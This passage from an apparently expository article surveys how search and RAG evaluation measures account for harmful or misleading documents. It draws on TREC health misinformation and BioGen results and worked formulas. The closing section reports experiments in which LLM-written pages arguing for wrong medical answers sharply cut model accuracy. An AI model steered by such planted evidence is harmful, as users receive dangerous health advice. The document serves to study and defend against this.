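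The problem with leaving pages out also occurred in real data. Carmel and colleagues trained a model to rank and filter product reviews and answers to shoppers' questions. Human experts had marked 21% of the reviews as spam, and 25% of the answers were unacceptable. nDCG<sub>min</sub> fell outside the range from 0 to 1 for 15.3% of the products and 6.7% of the questions. On the TREC web collections, it stayed in range when they scored at most the top 50 results, but went out of range for 9% to 25% of questions when they scored the top 300.

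In these experiments, Carmel and colleagues gave spam and unacceptable answers a gain of -10. They chose that number to punish such answers severely, and did not derive it from an estimate of damage. An answer could be unacceptable because it was offensive or misleading, but also because it said only "I don't know". The same formula could use gains based on how badly a page might hurt its readers, if someone supplied them.

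### Combining relevance with credibility

Another approach keeps relevance as it is and adds a second grade. Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017), in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, proposed several ways to combine the two. The simplest takes a weighted average of each document's relevance *Z<sup>r</sup>* and credibility *Z<sup>c</sup>*, then discounts it by rank as in DCG:

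$$\mathrm{WCS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda Z^r_i + (1-\lambda) Z^c_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The weight *λ* sets the importance of relevance. Dividing by the best total for the same documents gives a normalised score, NWCS.

When a measure averages relevance and credibility, high relevance can compensate for low credibility. On Lioma and colleagues' four-point scale, with equal weights, a completely relevant page with no credibility gets (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. A marginally relevant page of medium credibility also gets (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5, so swapping the two pages in a ranking does not change its score.

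They tested the measures on ten queries chosen to attract dubious pages, such as "Vaccines bad for children" and "Smoking not bad for health". Ten assessors each entered the queries into Google and graded the top five results. The average nDCG for relevance was 0.93, while an F-1 score (which combines precision and recall) for credibility was only 0.48. This was a small test on loaded queries, but it shows that a list can score very well on relevance while much of it is unreliable.

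NWCS mostly did not reflect the difference, averaging 0.94. For one set of results for "Digital tv surveillance", the credibility score was 0 and NWCS was 0.997. Lioma and colleagues say such cases occur because NWCS does not penalise low credibility more heavily on highly relevant pages. The normalisation probably contributes too. NWCS compares a list only with other orders of the same pages, so five unreliable pages in the best available order get the maximum score.

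Two other measures score the whole list separately for relevance (nDCG) and credibility, then average the two scores. The arithmetic mean was 0.71, and the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score, was 0.63. A developer who wants bad credibility to pull the combined score down would do better with the harmonic mean, which falls to zero if either score is zero.

Lioma and colleagues also proposed measures based on the positions of documents. One of them, NLRE, compares each neighbouring pair with two ideal orders, one by relevance and one by credibility, and adds a penalty when the pair is in the wrong order. Suppose H is the more relevant of the two burn pages and C the more credible. The order H, C has one credibility error, and C, H has one relevance error. With the equal weights used in the Google test, both lists score 0.75. A list whose pages are all equally relevant and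 equally unreliable scores 1, because no pair is out of order.

According to Carmel and colleagues, a later method by Maistro and colleagues (2021) can combine any number and any type of metrics, so in principle it could include harm. That would still require harm labels and a decision about how much they should count. Credibility labels can't replace harm labels, because a page from a reputable-looking clinic may give dangerous advice and an amateur's blog may correctly recommend running water.

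### Compatibility

Compatibility measures how closely a ranking resembles an ideal one. Clarke and colleagues used it to score the TREC health questions, and avoided negative gains by treating helpful and harmful documents separately.

1. List the helpful documents from best to worst. If several are equally good, put them in whichever order is closest to the ranking being scored.
2. Make a second list of the harmful documents, with the worst first.
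3. Measure how similar the search engine's ranking is to each list, using rank-biased overlap.
4. Subtract the similarity to the harmful list from the similarity to the helpful one.

Rank-biased overlap looks at the top result of both lists, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. At each depth *d* it calculates the share of documents that the lists have in common, and it takes a weighted average of those shares:

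$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

*A*<sub>1:*d*</sub> means the first *d* documents of list *A*. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink, so a lower *p* puts more emphasis on the top results.

In the burn example, the helpful list contains only C and the harmful list only H. If the search engine returns H and then C, the overlap with the helpful list is 0 at depth 1, 1/2 at depth 2, 1/3 at depth 3 and so on. With *p* = 0.95, the weighted average is 0.108. If C comes first, it is 0.158, the highest value a one-document list can reach. Dividing by that maximum gives a perfect match a score of 1.

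| Results shown | Help | Harm | Help minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, then H | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H, then C | 0.68 | 1 | -0.32 |
| H only | 0 | 1 | -1 |

The difference always lies between -1 and 1, and leaving out H improves it without breaking the normalisation. Unlike nDCG<sub>f</sub> with a gain of -2, it gives a higher score to showing both pages, with C first, than to showing nothing, because one point of harm cancels exactly one point of help. If harm counted double, the list C, H would score -0.37, which is lower than the score for an empty page.

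The subtraction also loses information. A search engine that returns many helpful and many harmful pages can score 0, the same as one that returns only irrelevant pages, though their users face very different risks. Reporting separate scores for help and harm avoids this.

Compatibility also depends on the labels used to build the two lists. The labels for the TREC health questions record whether a page is right about a treatment but not how badly the treatment could hurt someone, so a page that is wrong about ice can count the same as one that is wrong about a poison.

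### UDCG and passages that mislead a model

In RAG, a language model reads the retrieved documents before any person does. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for this setting, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). Its positive and negative terms are both based on the model's behaviour.

To score a passage, they give the model the question and that passage alone, with an instruction to abstain if the passage doesn't contain enough information. They then read off the probability that the model answers anyway. If the passage contains the information needed for the correct answer, this probability is its utility *u*. If it doesn't, the utility is the same probability with a minus sign. For *k* passages, the score is

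$$\mathrm{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U^{+} + \gamma\, U^{-}}{k}\right)$$

Here *U*<sup>+</sup> is the sum of the positive utilities, *U*<sup>-</sup> is the sum of the negative ones, and *γ* is the weight on the negative sum. Trappolini and colleagues use *γ* = 1/3. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>-*x*</sup>) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering from either burn page. C then has a utility of 0.9, and H, which lacks the correct answer, has a utility of -0.9. The score is 0.71 for C alone, 0.57 for both pages and 0.43 for H alone. Page order doesn't affect the score. A second version learns a separate weight for each position but performed almost the same.

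Trappolini and colleagues tested whether UDCG predicts correct answers. For each question, they made ten sets of five passages, asked a model to answer using each set, and ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. They compared this ranking with each measure's ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The test covered six models and five question collections, one of them biomedical.

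UDCG had a higher correlation than nDCG in all 30 combinations. For Llama 70B on biomedical questions, UDCG's correlation was 0.80 and nDCG's was 0.75. For Qwen 7B on questions from the PopQA collection, they were 0.40 and 0.24. The paper reports an average improvement of 36%, or 10 points, for the version with learned weights. The correlations it lists average 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for both versions of UDCG, which is an improvement of 10 points but only about 18%.

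The negative term accounts for a fairly small part of this. Removing it from the simple version lowered the correlation by an average of 4% on one collection, Natural Questions. UDCG requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The tests used only English questions with verifiable answers.

The negative term measures how much a passage misleads the model, not how much it could injure a person. A passage that makes the model name the wrong actor in a film can score -0.9, the same as the ice page. If the model usually abstains when it reads a dangerous page, that page has a utility near zero, even though a person who opened it might follow its advice.

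Penalties for misleading passages may also become outdated as models improve. Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, argues that recent models are often less easily distracted, and leaves such penalties out of the main score. For systems that are still easily distracted, Dallaire suggests a separate figure, Harm@K, which is the share of the top *K* passages graded 1 or 2 on a five-point usefulness scale, where 1 means "not relevant" and 5 means the passage responds clearly to the question. An article about growing tomatoes would therefore count toward Harm@K for the burn question, while a page that clearly recommends holding ice on bare skin could get a 5 and not count.

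## Health search tests in which documents were labelled helpful or harmful

A measure can subtract points for harmful pages only if someone has labelled them. Most research on ranking with such labels comes from TREC's Health Misinformation track, which began in 2019 as the Decision Track and ended in 2022. In 2020 the questions were about COVID-19, and the documents came from a crawl of news sites. In 2021 and 2022 the questions covered a wider range of treatments, and the documents came from the crawl of more than a billion pages described earlier. TREC explains on the track's web page that it ran the track because people who find misinformation may make decisions that waste money and put their health at risk.

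*Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, describes documents with incorrect information as "harmful and not merely non-relevant". A search engine therefore loses points for showing them, which is the track's main difference from ordinary relevance testing.

### How assessors labelled the pages

For 2022 the organisers wrote 50 yes/no questions, half with the answer yes and half no, and linked each answer to a source. One question was "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?" WD-40 is a spray lubricant, and the source for the answer "no" is a page on the brand's website.

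As in 2021, assessors graded each page's usefulness from 0 to 2, regardless of whether the page was correct. The guidelines from TREC (2022) reserve the top grade for pages that deserve a place among the first ten search results because they are detailed or their source looks highly credible. Halfway through the work, the organisers reminded assessors that a page recommending bleach injections could still count as credible if it cited many studies and was clearly written.

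For each useful page, the assessors also recorded whether it answered the question with yes, no or neither. The organisers compared each page's answer with their own to identify the correct and incorrect pages. In a second stage, they told the assessors the right answer and had them compare correct, very useful pages in pairs to find the ten best.

These judgments produced the helpful and harmful lists used to calculate compatibility. The harmful list puts very useful but incorrect pages first. A convincing page in favour of bleach would therefore receive full credit for usefulness under nDCG and also rank near the top of the harmful list.

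Below, "help" and "harm" mean a ranking's compatibility with the two lists. NIST's assessors assessed 45 of the 50 questions and found no harmful pages for eight of those 45, so the 2022 overview averages its scores over the other 37.

### Better relevance ranking raised both scores

The simplest ranking in the 2022 test used BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the query words they contain. It had a help score of 0.199 and a harm score of 0.149.

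A University of Waterloo group, competing as h2oloo, then reordered the BM25 results with monoT5, a language model trained on about 500,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages to predict whether a text is relevant. Both scores rose, help to 0.276 and harm to 0.194. In 2021, a similar model had also raised both scores for the group's BM25 results, help from 0.130 to 0.195 and harm from 0.123 to 0.153.

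*Vera* (2021), an earlier paper on the group's methods, had already warned that models trained on standard relevance data "might also promote harmful misinformation", even though that data is mostly credible text. A model that has learned to recognise pages about ice and burns will rank them higher whether they recommend putting ice on a burn or advise against it.

Reranking still raised the track's main measure, help minus harm, from 0.050 to 0.081, but whether a user was better off depends on which pages they read and believed.

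### A ranking built on inverted answers

One of the Waterloo group's rankings, hm22_ref_neg.mdt5, shows how little a relevance score can reveal about harm. According to NIST's *Runs*, the group had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, predict the answer to each question, then deliberately inverted the predictions. GPT-3 had been right on 43 of the 50 questions, so the inverted answers were right on only seven.

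The group turned each inverted answer into a sentence and ranked pages by their relevance to it. If GPT-3 answered no to the WD-40 question, the sentence would have been something like "WD-40 can be used to treat arthritis." The table compares this ranking with four others. The help and harm scores come from the overview, and the rest from NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results*.

| Ranking | nDCG for usefulness | Help | Harm | Incorrect pages in the top ten |
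|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.639 | 0.199 | 0.149 | 20% |
| Neural reranker, no predicted answers | 0.746 | 0.266 | 0.189 | 21% |
| The same reranker with inverted answers | 0.731 | 0.224 | 0.245 | 28% |
| Vera with GPT-3's answers | 0.734 | 0.320 | 0.116 | 15% |
| Vera with inverted answers | 0.689 | 0.152 | 0.299 | 31% |

By nDCG, the reranker with inverted answers is much better than BM25 and about as good as Vera, a method designed to demote wrong pages. However, its harm score is much higher than BM25's and about twice Vera's.

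The reranker with inverted answers also scored higher than BM25 on help, because it was good at finding pages on the topic and many of those were correct. Vera with inverted answers, however, was worse than BM25 on both help and harm, and its nDCG was still higher.

Giving points only to correct pages would not have solved the problem. NIST also calculated nDCG with labels that count a page as relevant only if it is both useful and correct. Vera with inverted answers then scored 0.564 and BM25 scored 0.553, even though BM25 had more correct pages in its top ten. This nDCG has no cut-off at ten results, so correct pages far down the list still raise the score. An incorrect page near the top lowers the score no more than an irrelevant page would.

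### Predicting the answer and demoting pages that disagree

The rankings with the least harm for their level of help mostly came from first deciding what the right answer was. *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024) describes the Waterloo group's system.

1. BM25 retrieves 1,000 pages.
2. A language model predicts whether the answer to the question is yes or no.
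3. GPT-3 rewrites the question and answer as a statement, such as "Wearing ankle brace does not help heal achilles tendonitis."
4. A neural reranker scores each page for relevance to the statement.
5. Vera, a model trained on labels from the 2019 track, estimates whether each page supports a yes or a no, and the system adjusts the page's score accordingly.

If *s* is a page's relevance score, *t* the probability Vera assigns to "true" (yes) and *f* the probability it assigns to "false" (no), the final score is

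$$\text{score} = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\times\begin{cases} t-f & \text{if the predicted answer is yes}\\ f-t & \text{if the predicted answer is no}\end{cases}$$

The group's best rankings used *λ* = 0.95. Suppose a page recommending ice on a burn has a relevance of 0.9 and *t* - *f* = 0.8, while a page advising against it has a relevance of 0.85 and *t* - *f* = -0.8. If the model predicts the answer "no", the ice page scores 0.855 - 0.04 = 0.815 and the other page scores 0.8075 + 0.04 = 0.8475, so the correct page ranks higher. If the model wrongly predicts "yes", the scores become 0.895 and 0.7675, and the ice page moves further ahead.

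Relevance still dominates the ranking at this setting. If relevance scores lie between 0 and 1, an incorrect page that scores more than about 0.105 higher on relevance than a correct one stays ahead, no matter how low Vera scores it.

Pradeep and Lin tested the parts separately. Their help scores differ slightly from the overview's, apparently because they average over all 45 judged questions.

| System | Source of the predicted answer | Help | Harm |
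|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 0.193 | 0.149 |
| Neural reranker | None | 0.284 | 0.194 |
| Neural reranker, question rewritten as a statement | GPT-3 | 0.328 | 0.126 |
| Statement and Vera's judgment alone (*λ* = 0) | GPT-3 | 0.284 | 0.097 |
| Statement, relevance and Vera (*λ* = 0.95) | GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.117 |
| The same | GPT-3 combined with Vera's reading of the top 50 pages | 0.346 | 0.089 |
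| The same | GPT-4 | 0.353 | 0.089 |
| The same | The organisers | 0.360 | 0.080 |

Much of the improvement came from rewriting the question, which cut harm from 0.194 to 0.126 and raised help before Vera adjusted anything. The version with combined answers was the best in the official test, with scores of 0.350 for help and 0.089 for harm in the overview. It beat a ranking that people made by judging snippets from the search results (0.287 and 0.140). The GPT-4 version and the one with the organisers' answers came later.

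Even with the organisers' answers, harm fell only to 0.080, a little over half of BM25's level. The remaining errors must come from the ranking steps, for example when Vera misidentifies what a page recommends or when a wrong page scores much higher on relevance than correct ones.

Predicting the answer was a separate task in 2022, and accuracy varied widely. A Waterloo team member who pasted each question into Google and took an average of 28 seconds to decide was right on 84% of them. CiTIUS, a group at the University of Santiago de Compostela, used software to compare a search engine's top result with "yes" and "no" versions of the question. It was right on only 62% and predicted "yes" for 18 of the 25 questions whose answer was no. Some of those errors may have come from the software misinterpreting the page, but a system that takes its answers from the top result will also repeat that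 result's mistakes.

Reranking search results by predicted answers helps little when the predictions are often wrong. Another Waterloo group reranked BM25 results using answers predicted by a statistical model of trust, which was right on 56% of the questions. The reranked results scored 0.210 on help and 0.142 on harm, barely better than BM25.

### Credibility as a substitute for correctness

Some groups tried to estimate a page's credibility instead of its correctness. Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, trained a classifier on features such as a page's reading level, the number of style definitions in its code, its popularity measured by links, and whether its address ended in .edu or .gov. They assumed that popular pages are reliable. None of these features depends on what a page recommends.

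CiTIUS tried both approaches in 2022 on the same kind of neural reranking, which alone scored 0.256 for help and 0.215 for harm. Using GPT-3's predicted answers reduced harm to 0.146 and help only slightly, to 0.246. Adding a credibility classifier reduced harm about as much, to 0.153, but lowered help to 0.190. These results come from only two systems by one group, though they fit the organisers' point about bleach.

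### The trade-off between help and harm

A search engine can get a low harm score by finding very little on the topic. In 2020, the ranking with the lowest harm score in NIST's *Results* was another CiTIUS entry, which scored 0.008 on harm but only 0.059 on help. In 2021, the leading automatic ranking with the lowest harm score got 0.022 on harm and 0.006 on help. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022) comment in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* that this ranking had retrieved neither helpful nor harmful information.

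Less extreme systems showed the same pattern. When Chaves Lima and colleagues reordered the top 200 results of one search by credibility alone, harm fell from 0.145 to 0.083 and help from 0.407 to 0.339. When they reordered BM25 results by an equally weighted average of relevance, credibility and an estimate of misinformation, help rose from 0.368 to 0.401 and harm stayed at about 0.12. They conclude that such methods tend to improve helpfulness "at the expense of harmfulness". Harm barely changed in the BM25 comparison, but all 13 of their rankings were above the track's median on both help and harm, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

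Zhang and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a system that combined ten models to estimate a page's usefulness, its credibility and whether it supported the treatment. The system treated the majority answer among the retrieved pages as correct. It scored 0.136 on help and 0.095 on harm, better on both than the official BM25 baseline (0.122 and 0.144). However, a majority vote will favour the wrong answer wherever most of the pages are wrong.

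The largest exceptions came from systems that had the organisers' answers, which were available to every group in 2020. That year, the Waterloo group's ranking h2oloo.m8 scored 0.490 on help and 0.016 on harm, while BM25 scored 0.366 and 0.125. Their nDCG scores for usefulness were almost the same, at 0.602 and 0.605. A developer who looked only at nDCG would have slightly preferred BM25, even though its harm score was nearly eight times as high.

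Even with the answers supplied, there was some trade-off between help and harm. Compared with h2oloo.m8, the group's ranking h2oloo.m5 had a higher help score (0.549) but about five times the harm score (0.080). It also had the highest nDCG of the year, 0.666. Help minus harm is nearly the same for both rankings (0.469 for h2oloo.m5 and 0.474 for h2oloo.m8), so choosing between them depends on how much extra help would justify the extra exposure to wrong advice.

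### Limits of the labels

The collections are small, so a few questions can change an average considerably. The harm scores are averaged over 32 questions in 2021 and 37 in 2022. In 2022, GPT-3 alone predicted 43 of the 50 answers correctly and GPT-3 combined with Vera predicted 44, a net gain of one question, while harm fell from 0.117 to 0.089.

**Each question has one declared answer.** The organisers declared ice unhelpful for burns, but the American Heart Association's guidelines allow wrapped ice in some cases. A page that explained this accurately and leaned towards saying ice helps could count as harmful. The organisers attach a disclaimer to every question saying that nobody should make medical decisions based on their answer.

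The organisers ranked incorrect pages by credibility in 2021 and by usefulness in 2022. Both rankings reflect how persuasive a page might be, not how badly it would injure someone who believed it.

**The labels apply to pages, not to written answers.** An answer engine might quote the one correct sentence on a harmful page, or leave the warning out of a helpful one. Assessors graded written answers only in other TREC tracks, which used biomedical questions. Pooling also means that a new search engine may retrieve harmful pages that no assessor judged, and these do not raise its harm score.

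### Later uses of the collections

Researchers still use the labels because few other collections separate harmful pages from irrelevant ones. In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada tried to predict from a query alone whether its results would be harmful, so that a search engine could warn the user or switch to a safer system. They asked GPT-4o to rate each query from 1 to 5 on qualities such as ambiguity and conflicting information. For BM25 on the 2022 questions, the ambiguity ratings had a correlation of 0.445 with the harm score. Traditional predictors of search quality, which use word statistics, reached at most 0.208. The ratings predicted harm less well when a neural model reranked the results, with a correlation of 0.312 for ambiguity.

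*Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by Prioritizing Topical Relevance* (2025) describes a RAG system that ranks documents by factual accuracy as well as relevance and writes an answer that cites scientific sources. The comparison on the 2020 collection is based on the top five and top ten documents retrieved, so it provides more evidence about the search than about the answers.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues used the labels to test a model's answers. They kept the 27 questions from 2021 that had at least one clearly helpful and one clearly harmful page, and gave the model each question with one page at a time. A second model checked whether each answer agreed with the organisers' answer.

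| Page given to the model | GPT-4.1 agreed with the organisers | GPT-5 agreed with the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| A helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| A harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% |

GPT-4.1 answered most of these questions correctly without a page, so the harmful pages often caused it to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly on its own. Amirshahi and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, which would have been high for wrong answers that repeated the page they were based on.

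## Biomedical answers graded for both citations and harm

TREC's BioGen (biomedical generative retrieval) track tested written answers instead of page rankings. In 2024 and 2025, experts graded each sentence of the answers on whether it might harm a patient and whether the documents it cited supported it. In 2025, the system whose citations best supported its sentences had more sentences graded as harmful than most other systems, while the system whose citations gave the least support had none.

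### How the experts graded the answers

*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 questions based on requests that non-clinicians had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. One question is whether sepsis requires hospitalisation if the patient is extremely thirsty but has no breathing or digestive symptoms. According to a background note, the patient's provider recommends going to hospital, but the patient has urgent deadlines and doubts that it is necessary.

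Systems had to answer in at most 250 words and could cite up to three documents per sentence. They chose from about 27 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so they could not cite web pages that recommend ice for burns or WD-40 for arthritis. Teams submitted 63 runs. Experts finished grading 16 of them and the organisers' own baseline.

The graders first decided whether each answer addressed the question at least partially. TREC calls the share of such answers "accuracy", but it is closer to relevance. They then gave each sentence one of four labels. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, define them as follows:

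- **Required:** a complete answer needs the sentence.
- **Borderline:** the sentence is relevant and perhaps good to know, but not required.
- **Unnecessary:** the answer does not need the sentence, for example because it only gives general background.
- **Inappropriate:** "The assertion may harm the patient".

Their example of an inappropriate sentence is fairly mild. An answer says that physical therapy reduces pain, but the patient's pain gets worse as therapists mobilise the hip, and the patient starts to doubt the treatment. Physical therapy often does reduce pain, so a PubMed abstract could easily support that sentence.

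Finally, the graders decided whether each cited abstract supported the answer's sentence, contradicted it, was on topic but neutral, or was irrelevant. An abstract counted as support only if at least one of its sentences agreed with that sentence and none contradicted it.

These labels produce two separate scores:

$$\mathrm{Harmfulness} = \frac{\text{harmful sentences}}{\text{all sentences}} \qquad \mathrm{Citation\ support\ rate} = \frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

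Suppose an answer about burns has five sentences, each with one citation that supports it. If one sentence recommends putting ice on bare skin, the answer has a citation support rate of 100% and a harmfulness score of 20%. TREC calculates both scores for each question and averages them over the 30 questions.

### Citation support and harm in the 2025 results

The table shows seven of the 17 fully graded runs. Coverage is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation.

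| Run | Citation support rate | Coverage | Accuracy | Harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 92.4% | 73.8% | 100% | 3.10% |
| Dalhousie, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 79.0% | 87.6% | 100% | 0.67% |
| Dalhousie, Llama 70B | 73.8% | 78.7% | 90% | 3.18% |
| hltcoe-multiagt, most harmful run | 73.0% | 74.5% | 100% | 4.24% |
| Organisers' baseline | 45.0% | 38.4% | 86.7% | 1.44% |
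| Udine, run 3 | 22.6% | 30.8% | 93.3% | 0% |

The first run, UAmsterdam_bergen_llama-8b, had the highest citation support rate of all 17 runs and the fourth-highest share of harmful sentences. It came from *Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions*, in which Bakker and Kamps at the University of Amsterdam compared small and large Llama models. A developer who chose between their two models by citation support rate would pick the smaller one, which had more than four times the larger model's share of harmful sentences.

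The larger model would score higher on coverage. The smaller model's citations were mostly good, but about a quarter of its sentences had no supporting citation, so it probably left many sentences uncited. The citation support rate excludes uncited sentences. The harmful sentences may have been among them, but the overview does not report which harmful sentences had support.

For the two Dalhousie runs, however, the citation support rate would have picked the safer one. According to NIST's descriptions, the runs used the same search and instructions but different models to write the answers. The version with DeepSeek-R1 had better-supported citations and no harmful sentences. Both versions also had a second model check every sentence against the cited abstracts, and sent failed answers back for rewriting up to 20 times. That check is close to a test of faithfulness, but 3.18% of the Llama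 version's sentences were still harmful.

Run 3 from the University of Udine resembles the running-water answer to the burn question, which was sound advice that the retrieved page didn't support. Experts labelled 69.5% of the run's sentences as required, the second-highest share of any run, and none as harmful. But fewer than a quarter of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Only about half of the abstracts it cited were relevant to the questions, so the model probably drew much of its text from training.

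### The correlation between citation support and harm

Gupta and colleagues do not report how the two scores are related. The figures below are a new calculation from the results they published.

Across all 17 runs, citation support rate and harmfulness have a Pearson correlation of +0.42. Runs with better-supported citations tended to have more harmful sentences. But the 95% confidence interval, about -0.08 to 0.75, includes zero, so the runs are too few to establish that the two scores are related.

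The positive correlation also depends heavily on four runs (the baseline and three from Udine), which all had citation support rates below 50% and harm scores below 1.5%. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.05. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about 0.29 for the full set.

If well-supported citations strongly predicted safety across these systems, the correlation would be well below zero, but the interval for all 17 runs barely extends below zero. The results therefore give little support to the hope that good citations make answers safer. TREC's description of the 2024 task relied on a similar idea, that if sentences are untrue, "presumably they will not be supported by references". The results also do not show that good citations make answers more harmful.

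A moderate protective effect is still possible. For the 13 runs with citation support rates above 50%, the interval is much wider, from about -0.51 to 0.59. Both intervals were also calculated as if the runs were independent, although several came from the same team and shared most of their software.

Other scores from the expert grading predict harm no better. The share of citations that contradict their sentences correlates only weakly with harmfulness (0.10). The nine runs with 100% accuracy averaged 2.0% harmful sentences, and the other eight averaged 1.7%.

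The 2024 results are also inconclusive. Experts graded 30 runs on 65 questions. Among the 28 runs with citations, the correlation between citation support rate and harmfulness is -0.21, but it changes to +0.26 when one run is excluded. That run had the highest harm score of the year (1.54%) and the lowest citation support rate (11.5%), along with 100% accuracy.

A correlation across runs cannot show whether the harmful sentences had good citations. A run could score well on citation support because of its harmless sentences while its few harmful ones had no support, or the reverse. Researchers could check this for 2024, because the sentence labels for 40 of that year's questions are public. *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the collection, which contains 5,162 sentences from 1,200 AI-generated answers.

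### Limits of the harm score

**Each score depends on very few sentences.** A single harmful sentence in one five-sentence answer would produce the larger Amsterdam model's score of 0.67%, since 1/5 divided by 30 questions is 0.0067. If every answer had five sentences, the smaller model's 3.10% would correspond to about five harmful sentences out of 150, and the highest score, 4.24%, to about six. Judging a few sentences differently could therefore change the order of the runs considerably.

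**Graders often disagreed about harm.** Clinicians graded the answers in the 2024 dataset, and the final label was the one that most of at least three graders chose. For sentences labelled "inappropriate", an average of only 51% of graders had chosen that label, compared with 82% for citations labelled as supporting. Random disagreement about harm would tend to make any real relationship between harm and citation support harder to detect.

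**Every harmful sentence counts the same.** Suppose two five-sentence answers each contain one harmful sentence. One tells the sepsis patient to stay at home and finish work, and the other gives a patient unrealistic hopes about physical therapy. Both get a harmfulness score of 20%, although the first could be fatal. Grading harm by severity would give them different scores.

In this formula, an answer's length affects the harm score more than the severity of the harm does. One harmful sentence in a three-sentence answer adds 1.11 percentage points to a run's average over 30 questions, while the same sentence in a ten-sentence answer adds 0.33. A system could therefore lower its harm score by adding harmless sentences. Some of that padding would show up in TREC's separate redundancy score, which is the share of unnecessary sentences.

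The harm score counts only harmful statements, so it doesn't capture dangerous omissions. An answer about sepsis may describe the illness accurately and contain no harmful sentences, yet never say that the patient needs hospital care. The omission could lower TREC's completeness score, but that score gives a missing warning no more weight than any other missing point.

The labels can count against cautious advice. The 2024 guidelines classed a recommendation to see a doctor as unnecessary if the patient had already contacted one or if a health care provider was asking. That makes sense for those readers, but an answer engine usually does not know who is asking. One question in the public dataset is whether someone can take Sudafed after using Afrin, both medicines for a blocked nose. When a sentence in an answer advised considering individual patient factors and consulting guidelines or a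 health care provider if uncertain, graders labelled it unnecessary.

### Automatic grading without a harm score

TREC also scored the 2025 answers and their citations with software, using the system described in *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026). The 2025 results include seven automatic scores, four for the answers and three for the citations, and none of them measures harm.

One of the seven scores is called "correctness", but it measures how much of an answer agrees with the documents relevant to the question. The most harmful run scored 67.18%, and the Dalhousie run with DeepSeek-R1, in which experts found no harmful sentences, scored 67.19%.

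The software also graded citations much more leniently than the experts did. It uses a Llama model to judge whether each cited abstract supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the sentence. Its citation support rate was higher than the experts' for all 17 runs, averaging 89% against 63%. Gupta and colleagues observe that the automatic citation scores aligned with the expert ones, and plan a detailed analysis. The two methods may rank the runs similarly, but a high automatic rate can still greatly overstate how many citations an expert would accept.

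Developers already use the automatic scores as evidence that their systems work. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports 98.77% automatic citation coverage and no contradicting citations, and says the coverage "directly validates the central design claim" of the system. An earlier submission listed under the same team had 74% automatic coverage, but experts found a supporting citation for only 50% of the sentences. The two submissions differ, so this does not show that the later score is wrong by the same amount.

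Gupta and colleagues recommend using the sentences labelled harmful in the public 2024 dataset to train and test software that detects such sentences. There are few examples, though. They report that 19 of the 30 systems in the dataset produced no harmful sentences, and the highest share for any system was 1.88%.

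## Experiments that feed models misleading or harmful sources

The BioGen scores compare finished systems, so they cannot show why a model wrote a harmful sentence. Controlled experiments get closer to the cause because researchers keep the model and question the same and change only the source documents. But researchers choose those documents, so the experiments don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. A model may repeat most of the errors planted in its sources and still mislead few users if real searches seldom return similar pages.

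In these experiments, a model can cause harm by giving bad advice on an honest question because a source misled it, or by accurately answering a request for help with something dangerous. The main studies graded answers for accuracy or safety but did not calculate faithfulness or answer relevance, so readers have to infer from the definitions of those metrics how the answers would have scored.

### False and misleading sources

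Amirshahi and colleagues found that harmful web pages roughly halved GPT-5's agreement with TREC's answers. They also tested pages that language models had written to mislead. The most effective kind was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, rather than rewritten from an existing page. When GPT-5 was given one of these pages, its answers matched TREC's only 2.6% of the time, and none of the other five models exceeded 4.4%.

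The models did better on 22 questions about COVID-19, where GPT-5 scored 80.2% with a harmful web page and 86.3% with no page. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models more heavily to resist COVID misinformation than claims about duct tape and warts, but did not test this.

The same experiments also provide good evidence that retrieval can help. When a question assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 scored 66.7% without a page and 93.0% with a helpful one. With neutral wording, a helpful page raised its score by only nine percentage points. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that models could stay accurate despite misleading documents if they were given helpful ones too, which matters because answer engines usually read several pages.

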